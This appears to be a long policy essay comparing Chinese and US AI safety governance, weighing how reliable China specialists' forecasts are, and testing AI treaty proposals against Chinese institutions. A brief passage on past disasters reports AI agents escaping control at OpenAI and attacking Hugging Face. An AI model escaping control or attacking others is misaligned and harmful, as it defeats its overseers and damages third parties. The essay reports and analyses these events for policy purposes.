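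The Chinese state pays for most of the work instead, through institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Their budgets cover much more than safety, so it is hard to tell how much goes to safety. Comparing donations alone makes China look worse than it is. But because independent money is scarce, a young researcher with an unpopular idea has few places to seek funding. ChinaTalk's writer, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, and concluded that in China worrying about AI is "more of a hobby". The shortage of independent money also fits the other evidence better than the idea that Chinese people don't care.

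Here is how the two countries compare on measures for which there is evidence about both:

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to assess catastrophic risk | No duty tied to a model's abilities; agent safety standard in draft | No comprehensive federal law; California since 2026, New York from 2027 | Zhang and colleagues, The Indian Express, The Standard |
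| Report of a serious incident | To the authorities; no duty to tell the public | No comprehensive federal duty to tell the public; California requires a report to the state within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Colville, Zhang and colleagues |
| Failing grade, summer 2026 | DeepSeek | xAI | Future of Life Institute |
| Charitable donations, all causes, 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion | ChinaTalk |

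China is not ahead on any of these measures, though the difference on the first two is largely due to California. It would be ahead on a measure such as state review of models before release, which is roughly what its admirers have in mind.

### Does official safety protect the public or the Party?

The China Media Project mainly objects that the reviews serve the wrong purpose. Its researchers argue that Chinese regulation of *anquan* puts the regime's political security first, and that the Party's goals limit what companies and scientists can do, whatever their own beliefs. A report by two research groups, cited in Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), likewise found that China was adding more and more political requirements to its technical standards for generative AI.

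The project also treats the censorship itself as a possible catastrophe. It cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who considers AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information a catastrophic risk. By that definition, some of what Beijing calls safety work increases catastrophic risk. People who define catastrophe as mass death or loss of control wouldn't count censorship, so careful readers of the same Chinese standard can disagree about whether it makes the world safer.

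One reply is that procedures built for censorship can serve other purposes. Zhang and colleagues argue that China already has pre-release reviews, banks of test questions and numerical pass marks, and could add questions about pathogens. The procedures can be reused this way, but the skills are harder to transfer. Judging whether a model really helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists and experiments, whereas a censor can recognise a forbidden opinion at a glance.

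The Party also has a selfish reason to guard against some catastrophes, because a devastating cyberattack could threaten its survival, whoever launched it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. However, Chen was writing about American models, so his warning does not show that the Party is cautious about China's own.

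Officials seem to worry less about loss of control than many Western safety researchers do. The think tank behind the coding tests ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near future. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Whether officials' lesser concern about loss of control amounts to neglect depends on how soon one expects AI that could escape control.

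### The argument from past disasters

In the report that a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called hawkish, the Center for a New American Security bases its case on China's wider record of accidents, mishandled crises and censored news. If factory managers cut corners on safety, AI developers may do so too. Officials who hide a small accident from their superiors give it time to grow, and censors keep the news from people elsewhere who could use it to protect themselves.

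The part about accidents is weaker. Industrial safety in China depends on a vast number of mines, factories and building sites, many of them far from Beijing, while only a handful of companies train the country's most advanced models. The CAC already deals with all of those companies that serve the public. The best-known escape by AI agents so far happened at an American company, OpenAI. China also has a national emergency system, built up since the early 2000s, with an established division of responsibilities and the power to mobilise resources quickly.

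The part about secrecy is much harder to answer. Colville, who now works at the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi. Z.ai used to publish a list of the software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were already public. It has since removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Schaefer expects China to respond to a major AI incident as it did to COVID-19, by withholding information about what had happened.

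American companies don't always come forward first either. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI published its own account. But Hugging Face was free to speak. If a Chinese company's agents attacked another Chinese company, both might report to the authorities and say nothing in public, and the rest of the world could spend weeks defending itself against the wrong threat or not defending itself at all. No such attack has come to light in China, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened.

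Some Chinese scientists worry about secrecy as well. Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing's AI safety institute, wrote about it on 30 September 2026 in Study Times, a newspaper the Central Party School publishes for officials. He warned that AI will sooner or later have its "Chernobyl moment" if the world keeps covering up problems. He also argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until they can guarantee control of it. Colville's list of his recommendations includes international red lines and human involvement whenever AI improves itself, but not a duty to tell the public about accidents.

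## How reliable specialists' judgements are

Kendra Schaefer's expectation that China would withhold information about a major AI incident is a forecast, as is the claim that Beijing would never slow its companies down. Readers who can't check the Chinese evidence may trust whoever knows the country best, but this makes sense only if knowing China makes someone better at predicting what it will do.

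### Tetlock's study and the tournaments that followed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether experts can predict politics. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Jason Collins explains the method in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts averaged 12 years of experience, and most had a doctorate. Tetlock gave them three possible outcomes for an event, such as low, medium or high economic growth, and asked how likely each was. The project took almost 20 years because he had to wait to see what happened.

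The experts were barely more accurate than someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. Simply predicting that the recent past would continue worked better, and statistical models did much better still. Expertise in the subject raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Louis Menand's New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as seeing no reason to think that leading area specialists judge a developing situation better than "attentive readers of the New York Times".

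Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the untrained public, did far worse than the experts. So the outsiders who did about as well as specialists were well-informed professionals. On China, such professionals often get their information from specialists. An AI researcher who forecasts Chinese policy from Ding's translations might score as well as Ding, but the field would still need Ding to produce them.

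The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, objects that Tetlock's questions were hard and the range of possible answers narrow, which favoured random guessing. Easier questions might have shown more of what experts know. For example, a specialist, unlike most newspaper readers, would know that the CAC usually signs a new AI rule first.

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy more than their subject knowledge did. He called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, and when events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. A hedgehog might attribute every Chinese AI policy to the Party's fear of unrest, or to a plan for world domination.

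Later tournaments showed that people can improve at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five teams compete on hundreds of questions, including some about clashes between China and Japan. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Training in how to avoid common biases and working in teams each improved accuracy by about 10%. The top 2% of forecasters, whom the team called superforecasters, did just as well the following year, so their success wasn't luck. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked less than a year ahead, whereas predicting whether Beijing would keep an AI agreement means looking many years ahead.

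There is less evidence on forecasts that far ahead, but it is more favourable to specialists. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error score 40% lower than that of other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. The study included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997.

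In a later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same team endorses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when events have causes regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. A country needs particular technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them, but borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to learn a regular pattern.

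*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports a similar result from two forecasting tournaments. Social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple models or the general public, but those with expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate.

### What carries over to China and AI

Treisman's explanation suggests that specialists should be good at predicting China's chip industry, because making advanced chips, like making bombs, takes specific machines and skills. RAND tested this by asking an expert workshop and an online crowd whether China would be able to produce advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, by 2026 and by 2030. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). This is a single comparison, and the 2030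 forecasts can't be checked yet.

Predicting who will lead the Party is more like predicting borders. In October 2022 MacroPolo ran a contest to name the seven members of the new Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. More than 1,000 people entered, some of them China specialists, and nobody got all seven, as MacroPolo's co-founder Damien Ma reported in *China's fantasy politics* (2022). Ma took this as support for Tetlock, but the result can't show whether specialists did better than other entrants, because someone with six correct names failed just like someone with one.

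Ma's other, more useful explanation was that analysts had relied too much on supposed norms, such as an informal retirement age, while Xi chose people he trusted. Some specialists had warned about this before the congress. Asia Society's *China's 20th Party Congress Leadership Reshuffle* called such norms "loose conventions" at best. In August, after studying 161 personnel changes, MacroPolo (2022) concluded that Xi had what amounted to a "super majority". Both were right about Xi's power, but that wasn't enough to identify whom he would choose.

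Most of what specialists do for the field is description, which is a different skill from prediction. Other readers of Chinese can immediately check whether a regulation contains the clause a specialist says it does. Tetlock's results are about prediction, so they don't count against this work.

Specialists' explanations are harder to test than their forecasts. After the 2022 party congress, The Wire China's *China's New Politburo Standing Committee* (2022) said of foreign analysts, "We missed the clues", and argued that they should have foreseen the result. That may be right, but clues are easier to pick out once the result is known. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) argues that a theorist's forecasting record provides little evidence of whether the theory is true.

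### Dated forecasts and what happened

Few people on either side of the debate have made forecasts about China and AI that are precise enough to check. The table includes some forecasts about Chinese politics more generally.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state has five years, perhaps ten, before it falls (2001) | Gordon Chang, author of *The Coming Collapse of China* | Wrong |
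| Chinese companies will be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030 (2017) | Triolo and Webster, China technology analysts | On course |
| Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown will affect Li Qiang's chances of promotion (2022) | Some China watchers | He rose to second place in the Party |
| Premier Li Keqiang has a 50% chance of staying on the Standing Committee (before the 2022 congress) | The crowd on CSET's forecasting site, Foretell | He left |
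| China's proposed data rules could stop its companies from building models like GPT-4 (2023) | A LessWrong commenter | Wrong |
| There is an 83% chance of a frontier AI lab in China before 2026 (question opened in 2023) | The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site | Right, in May 2024 |
| He Lifeng is the most logical counterpart for Bessent in AI talks (2026) | Sheehan, China technology analyst | Right |

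The China specialists in the table did reasonably well on technology policy and badly on elite politics, as Treisman's explanation would predict, but seven hand-picked cases are weak evidence. If specialists got 80% of yes-or-no questions right and AI researchers got 70%, a standard statistical test would need about 290 questions per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Statements about DeepSeek show why it is hard to add more rows. In July 2024 Sihao Huang, a RAND fellow who had recently spent a year in Beijing, told 80,000 Hours that China's leading language models were 1.5 to two years behind, and called it an "open question" whether they could keep up. Ten months later, Recorded Future put the gap for generative models at three to six months. That doesn't make Huang wrong, because he hadn't predicted whether they would keep up. He had also praised the engineering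 of DeepSeek's V2 model half a year before its R1 model made the company famous. Listeners would have learned which company to watch, but no scoring system would credit him for that.

Forecasts about AI talks can be just as vague. A week before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he couldn't be sure "with 100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, although Beijing had accepted the invitation, according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). The officials came, but Sunak's words would have fitted a 60% chance as well as a 99% chance. Some of the doubt was about Britain, since Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that his predecessor Liz Truss had urged him to reconsider the invitation.

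People disagree about what would count as success for American chip export controls. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes looking at China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. CSIS reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced advanced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei despite the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that Chinese models were catching up but that America still had a real advantage in computing infrastructure. Specialists who had predicted that the controls would "work" or "fail" could therefore each cite some of this evidence.

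A forecast from a Council on Foreign Relations briefing is easier to check. After Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a speaker at the briefing said that China didn't plan to make a chip as good for two years. This can be tested around the end of 2027.

### Keeping score

The Brier score measures how close a probability came to what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

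Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026*, wrote the Metaculus question in the table. The crowd gave it 83%, and the answer was yes:

(0.83 − 1)² = 0.03

If the answer had been no, the score would have been 0.83², or 0.69. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which is what Foretell's crowd scored on the question about Li Keqiang.

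The score also discourages exaggeration. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that Beijing will reject an American offer, but says 100% to sound tough. If her private estimate is right, her expected score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 she could have expected by saying 70%.

The field could keep such a record cheaply by asking specialists and AI researchers the same questions on the same day. The questions would have to be as definite as one on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page in late 2024, about whether a Chinese language model would rank in the top three on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard within 12 months. The Clark Center asked economists whether export controls would "contribute substantially" to American dominance in chips over ten years, but after ten years the economists could still disagree about what counts as "substantially".

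Scoring forecasts can't cover everything a negotiator needs to know. If Washington never offers to slow down AI development, nobody can score a forecast of how Beijing would respond. The political scientist Paul Poast also argues, in the discussion of Tetlock's long-range study, that policymakers would rather know what could change the odds than hear a single number.

### Access, money, careers and a small circle

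A researcher who relies on meetings with Chinese contacts will hear more from diplomats and internationally minded scientists than from the NDRC, so she might overestimate how much Beijing worries about AI. She also has a reason to be tactful in print, because she will need another visa. If she loses access, she may instead assume that officials she can no longer meet are more hostile than they are.

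Specialists can answer that much of their work uses public documents, which other people can check. Being inside the country doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Pundits are not prophets*, the Chinese economist Zhang Weiying complains that demographers in China often made wildly wrong forecasts of the birth rate, even though they had a mature science and plenty of data.

Funders can influence research just by choosing which questions to pay for. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for the write-up of Tetlock's long-range study. An organisation that spends money on distant risks would like to hear that long-range forecasting is possible, and the study's results were mildly encouraging on that point. But the write-up discloses the funding and lists the study's flaws at length, so readers can judge the result.

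Forecasters can advance their careers with wrong predictions that suit their audience. After missing his first deadline for China's collapse, Gordon Chang published a "2012 Edition" of his prediction with a new date, as The Diplomat's *Why Do People Keep Predicting China's Collapse* (2015) recounts. An opinion column in the South China Morning Post, *Why 'China doomers' are almost always wrong* (2024), argues that American politics rewards ideological affinity over accuracy. It also says Chang is the butt of jokes among sinologists, so it would be unfair to judge sinologists by his record.

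Established scholars have made similar predictions. In 2015 David Shambaugh, whom the Lowy Institute's *Shambaugh's China disaster scenario examined* calls a seasoned China expert, forecast the demise of the Chinese Communist Party. According to China Heritage, he added that insiders would "play along" until the system visibly began to unravel. On that account, we would expect China to look calm whether he was right or wrong.

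Specialists can be rewarded for sounding conciliatory or hawkish. An organisation that runs dialogues with China has to persuade donors that dialogue is worthwhile, while an analyst hoping for a security clearance may prefer to sound hawkish. No published count shows which pressure is stronger among people who work on China and AI.

In their long-range study, Tetlock and his colleagues tested a related suspicion, that specialists exaggerate the dangers that make their own field important. Proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other forecasters did, and border specialists underestimated change. These results favour specialists, but the researchers had promised participants anonymity, so nobody could gain an audience or a job by sounding alarmed. The earlier study was less favourable. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, it found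 that experts overpredicted rare events more than informed non-specialists did.

The small number of specialists also limits how much averaging their forecasts can improve accuracy. Averaging many forecasts helps when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Tetlock's hedgehogs were poor forecasters individually, but their views varied so much that their average forecast beat 95% of them. People who share sources and assumptions gain much less from averaging. MacroPolo's contest had more than 1,000 players, but having so many did not correct for a shared belief in the retirement norm.

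The same few people often write, review and cite the main accounts of Chinese AI policy, as they did with CnAISDA. They cite one another because few other people have done the work, but three reports that use the same interviews are still closer to one source than to three.

### Same facts, different advice

Specialists who agree about China can still recommend opposite policies. A 2025 RAND commentary said that American chip controls had repeatedly failed because Chinese buyers found loopholes and stockpiled chips, and recommended that Washington close the gaps. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* also expressed doubt that strict controls would work, but gave more weight to the risk that they would needlessly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

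Brookings argued that the dispute over selling H200 chips to China depended on whether superintelligence was imminent. If it is, a chip sold today could help China reach it first, and preventing that matters more than the lost sales. If it is decades away, the sales matter more, and China has time to build its own chips. Brookings thought that AI progress had reached a plateau, which now looks wrong because models improved rapidly in 2026. Its description of the disagreement is still useful, and fluent Chinese would not have helped anyone judge how close superintelligence was.

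China specialists can say whether companies would obey an order to stop training, or which ministry would resist it. But their policy advice often also depends on disputed questions into which they have no special insight, such as how much computing power a dangerous model needs, whether AI will soon automate AI research, and whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

People can still disagree about AI after sharing what they know. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate threats to humanity and gave them incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

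Some disagreements are about values. Elmgren and Guest could agree completely with Sheehan about what the CAC does and still disagree about working with it, because they might differ on how much censorship they would risk for safer models.

Different parts of a claim may need different experts to judge them. Other China specialists can check Kyle Chan's claim that Chinese policymakers think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. People who study AI are better qualified to judge whether the policymakers are right, but they disagree among themselves too.

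## Testing treaty proposals against Chinese institutions

One way to test the value of China expertise is to see what an expert would change in a proposed AI agreement. In 2025 a participant in a policy sprint, a short research event run by Apart Research, did this for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. The participant expected the plan to face difficulties in China because it relied on assumptions about government that don't hold in a one-party state.

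ControlAI's plan to prevent AI from causing human extinction has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies would keep rivalry between states from destroying these controls. In the third, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. Independent national regulators would enforce the rules. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a separate ControlAI brief, describes three licences. A developer would need one for any training run above 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs). A data centre would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. The third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. Regulators could also delete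 systems with forbidden abilities, such as improving other AI systems, and prosecute their developers.

The critic examined only the first phase and questioned four assumptions: that regulators can be independent, that local governments carry out central orders, that companies police themselves, and that a government will keep its commitments once it no longer needs foreign chips.

### Regulators and the Ant Group listing

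The critic's best-known example of political interference is Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba. Ant planned to start trading on 5 November 2020 after the largest share offering in history, worth about $35 billion. China's securities regulator had approved the listing in October, according to Axios' *How we got here* (2020). Late that month, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly attacked the country's financial regulation. On 2 November, the central bank and the regulators for banking, securities and foreign exchange summoned Ma and two other executives, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020). The listing was halted the next day.

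The Shanghai Stock Exchange formally suspended Ant's listing, though one version of the critique says the securities regulator blocked it. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and a change in financial technology regulation as reasons Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. That explanation may have been genuine, because Fortune (2020) reported that Ant would face the same limits on capital and leverage as a bank. But the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Malay Mail (2020), reported that Xi had personally made the decision. Its sources were unnamed Chinese officials, so outsiders can't confirm the report.

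The Ant case supports the critic's claim that Chinese regulators can't act independently of the leadership. But it fits poorly with the critic's main fear, that officials and companies will press a regulator to overlook a forbidden training run, because political pressure made Ant's regulators stricter. The leadership stopped a $35 billion listing two days before trading, and it could also stop a training run if it wanted to.

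Angela Zhang, a law professor, gives a better reason to worry in *Agility Over Stability* (2022), which treats the Ant case as part of a pattern and not just a rebuke to Ma. China's top leaders are generalists who rely on regulators for information. While the leaders favour growth, technology companies lobby them and regulators avoid any action that might hurt a favoured industry, so the leaders learn of problems late. When a crisis looms, they launch a campaign, and regulators who had been too lenient become very aggressive, with little to fear from the courts.

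Late action is less effective against some dangers than others. In July 2021 the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Regulators had suggested that Didi delay the listing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zhang cites. The government could still punish Didi afterwards, but a campaign that starts after a company has trained and copied a dangerous model may be too late. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the interviewer notes Zhang's view that regulators were then going easy on AI to help Chinese companies compete.

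The critic would ask for competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry. There, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. The critic says this arrangement is a success by most accounts.

China's cooperation with the IAEA is a limited precedent for a treaty on superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, so the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities that China has offered. A treaty on superintelligence would have to cover the sites a government would least like to offer. The incentives also differ, because an AI company might gain a great deal by crossing a forbidden threshold, whereas the operator of a nuclear power station gains nothing from an accident.

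### Local officials and falsified air data

Even if the leadership wants to keep a treaty, it has to rely on provinces and cities for much of its daily enforcement. Local leaders are more likely to win promotion if they deliver growth, investment and prestige, and many have informal deals with local businesses. The critic imagines a laboratory that becomes a "regional champion", where local officials help shape its safety tests and delay inspections.

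The precedent is China's air pollution plan of 2013–2017. According to the critic, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. The critic writes partly from experience of those years and doesn't estimate how much of the data was false, which would require comparing the official readings with independent ones. The account is still useful because it shows a motive and a method that would apply to AI.

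How far they would apply depends on what inspectors must check. Monitoring the few companies that train China's most advanced models would be much easier than monitoring every polluting factory. But ControlAI's second licence would cover any data centre with the equivalent of about 100 H100s, and poorer provinces have tried to attract this kind of investment. The critic mentions cloud computing centres in Guizhou and Anhui's support for the AI company iFlytek. An official who had spent years attracting a data centre would have a good reason not to look closely at how it was being used.

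The critic recommends more central control and indirect monitoring of local officials. A treaty body could offer these officials equipment and training, as the IAEA does, and use the contact to watch what they do. The critic suggests this approach because the treaty's drafters can't openly say they distrust one country's local officials. It might be less effective now that the critic has explained it on a public forum.

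Central inspectors would also need to understand training records, so the government would be competing with AI companies for engineers. Central inspection would stop Hebei from deceiving Beijing, but a skilled inspectorate that answered only to Beijing would also make it easier for Beijing to deceive Washington, if it wanted to.

### Companies and Party committees

ControlAI's plan takes examples from industries such as pharmaceuticals, where Western companies maintain internal review boards because they fear liability. The critic doubts that Chinese technology companies would do the same. They face fierce competition, thin profit margins and unpredictable penalties, so they have often found ways around the rules, and their internal oversight bodies have been too weak to object.

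In the critic's scenario, a company trains several models that are each below the licensing threshold, partly on smuggled chips, passes an audit and then merges them into a far more capable one. It is doubtful that merging would add that much ability. A more plausible trick would be to spread one training run across several unlicensed data centres, and ControlAI's own thresholds show how much this would help:

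10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

A data centre just below the second threshold would therefore have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach the first, but ten working together would need about 116 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at full speed and distant data centres are slow to exchange data. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats splitting a run this way as a problem of accounting and attribution. The monitors may see every part of the run without realising that the parts belong together.

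The critic adds that DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed almost as well as much larger Western models with far less computing power, so the threshold may become outdated. But needing fewer chips doesn't remove the dependence on foreign ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with earlier American export rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

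The technical remedies include saving copies of a model at intervals during training, checking training records against the computing power a company declared, and building monitors into chips. All need cooperation from data-centre operators, Chinese chipmakers and officials. The critic suggests getting it through the Party committees that already exist inside technology companies and research institutes. A committee can see what a visiting inspector can't, and it can report to higher officials without asking the chief executive.

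The critic cites research that associates Party involvement with more transparent food safety regulation and better corporate governance. The research shows a correlation, and the Party has an obvious interest in preventing food scandals anyway. The main drawback of relying on Party committees is that they answer to the Party. They could be the best enforcement mechanism in either country while the leadership wanted to comply with the treaty, but they could also keep the engineers quiet if the leadership changed its mind.

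### When cheating pays

This makes the fourth assumption the most important one. The critic points out that North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could build nuclear weapons, and that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a priority. China still struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reasons to honour an agreement that keeps foreign markets open, but those reasons will weaken as its own chips improve.

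A simple inequality shows how this works. A state complies as long as:

benefit of complying > (1 − p) × gain from cheating − p × penalty

Here p is the chance of getting caught. The benefit is whatever the state gets only by following the rules, chiefly a lower risk that one of its own laboratories loses control of a dangerous system. To take invented numbers, suppose the benefit is worth 20 points, successful cheating is worth 100, and p is 50%. A state caught cheating would lose 80 points, 60 from lost access to foreign chips and 20 from other sanctions. The expected value of cheating is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, which is less than 20, so the state complies.

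Once the state makes its own chips, the penalty falls to 20. Cheating is now worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, so the state cheats.

| Situation | Benefit of complying | Value of cheating when p is 50% | Result | Chance of detection needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs foreign chips | 20 | 10 | Complies | Above 44% |
| Makes its own chips | 20 | 40 | Cheats | Above 67% |
| Makes its own chips, but its leaders greatly fear loss of control | 50 | 40 | Complies | Above 42% |

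The last row shows that leaders' beliefs about the danger can matter as much as chips. If they think superintelligence would probably escape their control, they would see cheating as likely to destroy them.

China appears to be in the first row for now. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies have. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks China would probably break any agreement today. He proposes closing every loophole in the export controls so that the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24 and Beijing negotiates out of fear.

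Under this plan, full export controls would remove the same 60 points from the inequality's penalty as self-sufficiency would, because a threat to cut off chips doesn't work on a country that already can't buy them. McGuire expects fear of a United States with much better AI to make up for the lost points, and thinks that better AI would also make cheating easier to detect. Both are possible, but he also writes that an agreement would be impossible to verify under present conditions, so his plan depends heavily on an improvement in verification that hasn't happened yet.

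The critic prefers to give China more to lose: advanced chips with built-in monitors, access to markets, prestigious roles in international projects, and a share of the profits from safe AGI. This has the opposite weakness, because every chip sold before China cheats also makes cheating more rewarding. If the extra chips raised the gain from 100 to 140, the state would cheat, because cheating would be worth 30 points even with the full penalty of 80.

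ControlAI has since put more emphasis on incentives between countries. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country stops alone. That addresses a government's fear of being left behind, but not secret cheating by another government that has promised to stop.

A government can also leave a treaty openly. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship building and seemed to work for about a decade before Japan withdrew. Better detection does not help when a country announces its departure. The inequality also treats the state as a single decision-maker, although some officials who would run a Chinese programme might gain from it even if China lost.

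### How much applies to the United States

The inequality implies that the United States may be more likely than China to cheat today, because China can't cut off the American supply of chips. The critic makes the same point about self-sufficient countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which China does most of the verifying and the United States is the country being checked.

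The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes the strongest argument that the two countries differ. It argues that the rule of law would make American companies mostly obey a treaty, while the Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. It concludes that Beijing likes arms control because it intends to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. The asymmetry is real. An American company that suspected a rival of breaking the rules could go to court or to the press, and Zhang's work confirms that Chinese courts do little to restrain the government. But the Party's ability to ignore a treaty doesn't show that it plans to, and its control over companies would also let it enforce one.

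American institutions also fall short of ControlAI's assumptions. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. No law set out the conditions for such actions. As in the Ant case, political leaders stopped a product without an independent regulator, although American companies have a better chance of challenging such a decision than Chinese ones.

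Self-policing looks no more reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for regulation, reports that all three leading American developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years. Those commitments were voluntary, so this doesn't disprove the claim that American companies would obey a law. But a law can only require what someone can measure, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in comments on a proposed federal framework that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or self-improvement, and that a government centre would have to develop them with the companies it was measuring.

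The second assumption fits the United States least, because states such as California have regulated advanced AI more strictly than Congress has. The critic concludes that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than China.

### Whether foreign inspectors are enough

If each country could check the other directly, it might not matter whether either had an independent regulator. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would have each government run its own verification of the other. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training above a lower threshold would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and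 a joint technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. Because American inspectors would be present, the plan would not require the CAC to defy the Party.

This answers much of the critic's first objection, but a Chinese body would still have to get the inspectors into the building. In the compute agreement that Daley describes, national law obliges laboratories, cloud companies and data centres to keep tamper-evident records, and domestic agencies do much of the work. The treaty therefore needs a Chinese agency that understands the technology and that companies obey, but the agency doesn't have to be independent of the leadership. No Chinese agency has clear responsibility for this, and a negotiator could more practically demand that China give one that responsibility than demand an independent agency.

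Inspections are also useful to spies. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI has a similar problem, because one data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and the army. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government limits access to protect its secrets, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying, and the rival's politicians demand even more access.

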